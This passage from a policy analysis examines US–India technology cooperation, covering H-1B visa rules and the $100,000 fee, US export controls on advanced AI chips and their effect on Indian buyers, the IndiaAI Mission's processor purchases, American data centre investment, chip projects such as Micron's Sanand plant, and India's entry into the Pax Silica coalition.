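The Commission wanted to double the number of green cards for workers and to give one to every foreigner who earns a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university. Doubling the total would help less than it might seem, because the 7% limit for each country would still apply. In the example, India would get 5,600 green cards a year against a demand of 30,000. The proposal for doctorates would do more for AI research. The House of Representatives passed a version of it in February 2022, but Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act that summer.

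### What iCET did about visas

The two sides agreed on a standing mechanism for mobility, but the fact sheet for the second iCET meeting, 17 months later, contains no visa measure.

During Modi's visit in June 2023, the State Department announced a trial that would let some temporary workers renew their visas without leaving the United States, and said it intended to open consulates in Bengaluru and Ahmedabad. These steps save workers time and airfares, and can spare some of them months stuck abroad. But the White House did not credit the steps to iCET, and talks between officials could not have changed the visa quota or the 7% limit, because Congress sets both.

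Student exchange was also very one-sided. The United States had issued a record 125,000 student visas to Indians in the previous year, while the fact sheet offered scholarships for up to 100 more American undergraduates to study or work in India.

### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a 12-month proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the United States unless their employer paid $100,000. The Secretary of Homeland Security could exempt people, companies or whole industries in the national interest, according to Envoy Global's *Trump Signs Proclamation Restricting H-1B Entry* (2025). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee* records that the immigration service later said the fee was mainly for workers outside the country who had no valid H-1B visa. An Indian graduate of an American university who moved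 to an H-1B visa without leaving the country would usually not be affected.

The courts have disagreed about the fee. A federal court in Washington upheld it against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce. In Massachusetts, where 20 states had sued, Judge Leo Sorokin struck it down on 8 June 2026. He ruled that it was a tax, which only Congress can impose, and that it violated administrative procedure law (JURIST, *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*, 2026). The court paused this ruling four days later (CUPA-HR, *District Court Stays Order to Vacate H-1B Proclamation Fee*, 2026). On 24 July an appeals court refused to let the government keep charging the fee during the appeal (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The law firm Fredrikson does not expect the appeals court's final decision until 2027.

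Trump renewed the fee anyway in September 2026. The extension runs to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Employers do not have to pay the fee unless a higher court steps in.

The only measured effect comes from Trump's own proclamation, which attributes a 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms to the fee (Kulkarni, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*). These firms recruit heavily in India, so Indian applicants were probably affected most. But the figure covers registrations by one type of company, not the number of Indian applicants or visas issued. Visas are capped at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and other employers may have taken the places. A rule adopted in December 2025, which gives better-paid jobs a higher chance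 in the visa lottery, would also have deterred these firms. The effect on students is even harder to isolate, because most of those already in the United States were exempt and the government had stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for several weeks in 2025, before the fee existed.

### Arguments for and against the fee

Trump argues that employers have abused the programme by hiring foreigners for less money while cutting Americans' wages and jobs, and that a high fee limits hiring to the workers a company really needs. This argument has some merit even for a technology alliance. A random lottery gives a routine programmer the same chance of a visa as a leading AI researcher. A company that pays its best AI researchers millions of dollars would hardly notice the fee, and would face less competition for visas from outsourcing firms.

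Much research happens at institutions that cannot pay the fee. The 20 states argued that it held back hiring and research at their universities, according to Foley & Lardner's *Immigration Now (at Least for a While) Costs Less* (2026), and the Chamber of Commerce called it unfair to start-ups and smaller companies. The fee for a single worker is more than the NSF spent on its average joint project with India in 2022. The fee favors workers whose employers can afford it, but an employer's budget is a poor guide to the value of a young scientist in a university laboratory. National-interest exemptions could have solved this problem, but a university would have had to recruit without knowing whether it would get one.

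### Loss or gain for India

Indians have long debated whether the emigration of engineers hurts their country. Taxpayers subsidise the IITs, and many of the best graduates leave. But emigrants send money home, some return with experience and capital, and the hope of an American job draws many more Indians into computing than will ever get a visa. The Indian government mostly treats emigration as a gain. In response to the fee, its foreign ministry warned of disruption to families and said that the movement of skilled people had helped both economies.

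Amitabh Kant, a former head of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, predicted instead that the fee would hold back American innovation and send laboratories, patents and start-ups to Indian cities. This is plausible for large companies, which already run hundreds of engineering centres in India and can employ someone in Bengaluru if they cannot bring them to California. Most American universities and small start-ups have no such centres, so they are more likely to lose the person altogether.

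## Export controls, computing power and chip supply chains

The Commission wanted the two governments to align their export controls, investment screening and intellectual property rules. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or know-how abroad. India mostly wanted relief from the American controls. Senior Indian officials told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that exemptions and lighter regulation were a major objective of iCET, and many in India wanted a blanket waiver from the US rules on arms exports. Washington refused, but in 2024 it gave Australia and the United Kingdom a broad exemption.

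### How a US licence requirement reaches an Indian buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. Suppose an Indian cloud company orders servers with Nvidia chips from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The sale goes through these steps:

1. The seller checks whether US law covers the servers. It covers American goods anywhere in the world and many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so buying from Taiwan does not avoid the rules.
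2. The seller finds the product on a control list. Advanced AI chips mostly have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090.
3. The seller looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the code and the group together usually decide whether the sale needs a licence.
4. The seller checks the buyer and the intended use. A blacklisted buyer, a Chinese parent company or a link to a weapons programme can create a licence requirement even where the destination does not.
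5. If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments and can attach conditions. The Indian company supplies documents on its owners and plans, and may need US permission again if it resells the servers.

India does well at the third step. In August 2018 BIS moved India into group A:5, which consists mainly of close US partners, and stopped requiring one class of national security licence for exports there, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* (2018). India is also not in any of the "D" groups, which list countries of concern, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

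Chaudhuri and Bhandari report that less than 0.5% of US exports to India need a BIS licence. BIS refuses 500 to 800 of the more than 40,000 applications it receives worldwide each year, at most 2%, and the trend for India is similar. For most Indian buyers, the problem is paperwork and delay. In June 2023 the two governments launched a Strategic Trade Dialogue, which addressed this through workshops for companies and direct contact with US officials. Some Indian entrepreneurs then got licences in three or four months instead of a year or more. But Indian buyers hardly use the licence exemption that came with the 2018 change. It covered about $7.7 million of trade with India in 2022, compared with $1.3 billion for other countries, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari could not explain the gap.

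### The promise on supercomputers

The United States and India have disagreed over supercomputers since the 1980s, when the United States restricted sales of Cray machines to India and India began to build its own. In 1998 the US government still classed India as a "tier three" country for such exports, alongside Pakistan, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). A 1997 law, reprinted in Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, required exporters to give the government ten days' notice before shipping fast computers to such countries, so that officials could object. Later presidents raised the speed threshold many times, but the law remained.

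At the first iCET meeting in January 2023, the White House promised to work with Congress to lower barriers to exports of high-performance computers and source code to India. That September, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Andy Barr introduced U.S. Congress' *Technology Exports to India Act* (2023). It would have let American companies sell digital computers and electronic assemblies to India without a Commerce Department licence, according to its sponsors' statement in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *India Tech Exports Bill Introduced*. The bill's description closely follows the heading of the relevant section of the 1997 law, so the sponsors presumably wanted to exempt India from it. The bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee and apparently never became law.

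The executive branch did more by itself. In January 2025 BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, from its Entity List, which names buyers that exporters need special licences to supply. About 300 Indian organisations were on the list in the late 1990s.

### The January 2025 cap on AI chips

In the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have limited India's access to the most advanced AI chips. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy the chips almost freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and India was in the middle tier with most other countries.

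BIS capped each middle-tier country at 790 million in "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip counts for 15,832 TPP, so the cap equals about 49,900 H100s. The familiar figure of 50,000 chips is therefore a three-year total, as *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) reported. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* wrongly gave it as an annual limit.

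Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards the cap. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. An Indian company that passed a security review could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years outside the cap, and an approved American cloud company could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in India. The cap would have been hardest on Indian cloud companies without special approval, while their American competitors could have kept expanding.

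The reaction in India was mixed. According to Mathew's summary, Jatin Grover of the Indian newspaper The Financial Express argued that the cap would not affect India because the government planned to start with only 10,000 processors. This was too optimistic, as the government's plans soon outgrew the cap. Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) traces Indian anxiety about chip supplies to the rule, which placed India alongside many countries that are not US allies.

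On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would withdraw it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule. BIS said it would have held back American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the research company Kharon. India was one of these countries, but nothing in the announcement suggests that India had special influence on the decision.

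### Which rules apply in late 2026

The 2025 rule remained in place for 18 months but was not enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on 19 November 2026 and added new licence requirements. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because of the risk that chips will leak to China, but India is not on that list.

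| Who wants the advanced chips, and where | US licence |
|---|---|
| An Indian or American company, in India | Normally not needed |
| A company with a Chinese parent, in India | Needed |
| A data centre in India that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Needed |
| An Indian company, in Singapore or Malaysia | Needed |
| An American company, in Singapore or Malaysia | Not needed if the seller reports the sale |

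In May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The restriction on renting chips is new. Until November, a data centre in India could legally rent a Chinese company chips that the company could not buy (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The threshold for this restriction is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 760 H100s, which a large Indian data centre could exceed with one Chinese customer.

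India could lose its favourable position. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting other officials, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status. Chip companies also screen customers themselves, and in July 2026 Nvidia reportedly drew up a list of approved customers in parts of Asia to stop smuggling. Analysts quoted in *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) expected slower deliveries and more paperwork for Indian start-ups and small cloud companies, but little effect on the government's AI programme.

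### Did India align its own rules?

India's export controls already resembled American ones when the Commission made its proposal. Between 2016 and early 2018, India joined three of the four main international export control groups, those covering missiles, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. China has blocked its entry to the fourth, which covers nuclear supplies. India has apparently not copied the US restrictions on AI chips for China, though it makes no such chips itself. The November rule gives India some reason to keep its controls strict, because BIS considers a listed country's own controls and its help with enforcement when deciding on licences, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026).

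India and the United States screen foreign investment out of similar concerns, but their systems differ. Since April 2020, India has required government approval for investors from countries that share a land border with it, which in practice mostly means China. The United States reviews individual deals for security risks, whatever the investor's country. It gives easier treatment to some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but had not extended this to Indian investors by 2025. There was even less progress on intellectual property. In 2025 the US Trade Representative still had India on its "priority watch list" of countries with weak protection.

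So the two systems have much in common, but India adopted most of the common parts before October 2020 and for its own reasons.

### Processors for India's public AI programme

Under TRUST, Trump and Modi promised a roadmap for large-scale AI infrastructure of American origin in India. It would identify obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting data centres, and set milestones. They also promised to cooperate on access to processors. The roadmap was due by the end of 2025, but the governments have apparently not published it. The February 2026 trade framework added a promise to increase trade in AI processors and other data centre equipment. That was reassuring after the 2025 rule, but it gave Indian buyers no legal right to chips.

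India's own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, began in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. Private cloud companies install processors, and the government subsidises their use by researchers, start-ups and public bodies, who pay less than a dollar an hour on average. The original target was 10,000 processors, but the programme had about 38,000 by early 2026. The government announced another 20,000 that February.

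The programme's planned total of 58,000 processors is higher than the 2025 cap for the whole country, even without counting the chips that private companies buy. The comparison is rough, because the programme includes some less powerful processors and some that arrived before 2025. Still, the withdrawal of the cap probably did more for Indian computing power than anything the two governments promised under iCET or TRUST.

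### Why American companies are building data centres in India

Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion in India, Amazon $35 billion and Google $15 billion, each over four or five years. The amount for AI and data centres is less than the $67.5 billion total, because Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses, including online shopping.

The companies announced these plans between October and December 2025, when Indian exports faced 50% tariffs and TRUST had held no review meeting. This timing suggests that government cooperation was not the main cause. The companies also had strong commercial reasons to invest, since India has hundreds of millions of internet users, many software companies that buy cloud services, and rules that require some data, such as payment records, to stay in the country.

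Tax policy helped too. The state of Andhra Pradesh offered Google cheap land and other incentives for its data centre in Visakhapatnam. In February 2026 the national government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the rest of the world from Indian data centres. The tax holiday came after the three big announcements, so it cannot explain them unless the companies expected it, but it could affect how much of the money they spend.

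TRUST may have given the companies some confidence that the United States would let them ship chips to India. But even the 2025 rule would have let approved American cloud companies install many chips there, so commercial interest is the better explanation.

### Chip projects from announcement to output

Micron's plant in Sanand, Gujarat, is the furthest along. Micron makes the chips on silicon wafers at its factories in other countries, and the Sanand plant cuts the wafers into individual chips, then packages and tests them. Micron announced the plant in June 2023, during Modi's state visit, and began construction that September. Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected it to be ready by 2025. Modi opened it in February 2026, and Micron planned to process tens of millions of chips there that year.

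The plant costs $2.75 billion, of which Micron pays up to $825 million. The national government and Gujarat cover the other 70%, about $1.9 billion, or $385,000 for each of the 5,000 direct jobs promised. Some economists think such a subsidy race could be "ruinous", and electronics industry veterans find Malaysia and Vietnam far more attractive for the chip supply chain. Chaudhuri and Bhandari reply that the aim is security of supply as much as employment, and that many packaging companies that have moved to Southeast Asia are Chinese. This is a fair defence of having some packaging in India, but it does not justify the size of the subsidy.

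Chaudhuri and Bhandari also say that Micron's investment was not a direct result of iCET, though they think the improved US–India relationship helped. The Chinese government had declared Micron's products a security risk in May 2023, so the company needed to diversify. India had extended its chip subsidies to packaging plants and settled Micron's tax treatment in less than six months. The subsidy alone probably explains most of Micron's decision.

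Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, promised in June 2023 to train 60,000 Indian engineers using software that simulates a chip factory. It started with a pilot at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and planned to expand to other universities. About 2,800 students were expected to take part in 2024, a pace at which reaching the target would take more than 21 years. Lam has apparently not published a later total, so on the last known figures the scheme is running but well short of its goal. Simulator training is useful preparation but does not replace work in a factory.

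The fabrication plant for national security has made the least visible progress. Biden and Modi announced it in September 2024 as a partnership between the US Space Force and two Indian companies, Bharat Semi and 3rdiTech. The plant would supply both countries' armed forces, as well as commercial buyers, with chips made from materials such as gallium nitride and silicon carbide for use in sensors, communications and power electronics. It was not among the ten chip projects that the Indian government had approved by August 2025, and there is no public sign that it has produced anything.

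An earlier American programme to buy military chips from trusted factories struggled because military sales never exceeded 2% of any participating company's total. Chaudhuri and Bhandari therefore welcome the plan to sell to commercial customers as well. The Indian plant has no established commercial business, so it would still have to find those customers.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025. Its members sign a short, legally non-binding declaration. They agree to build supply chains with trusted partners, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They also agree to reduce dependence on any one country and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The declaration includes no budget, tariff cuts or exemptions from export controls.

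India was not among the first signatories, which included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Most of these countries have important chip companies or other advanced technology industries, while India had no commercial chip factory in operation. India's opposition blamed the omission on the poor relationship between Trump and Modi, but Helberg, who leads the coalition, said the trade dispute was a separate matter. In January 2026, three weeks before the trade deal, the US ambassador announced that India would be invited. A deal was therefore not a strict condition, although improving relations surely helped.

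India joined the Pax Silica coalition on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which gave it a place in the coalition's meetings and a channel for complaints. In June, after restrictions involving the AI company Anthropic raised fears of a "kill switch", Indian officials said that Washington had promised continued access to American AI, according to *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026). Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India also joined a US-led declaration on chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing in November.

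Membership did not change the export rules for India. In practice, India could already buy advanced chips without a licence, and Singapore was subject to the licence requirement of November 2026 despite being a member.

The harder part for India is depending less on China. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) calls the pact "a new dilemma" for India. The declaration provides no money to replace the Chinese supplies that Indian factories still need.
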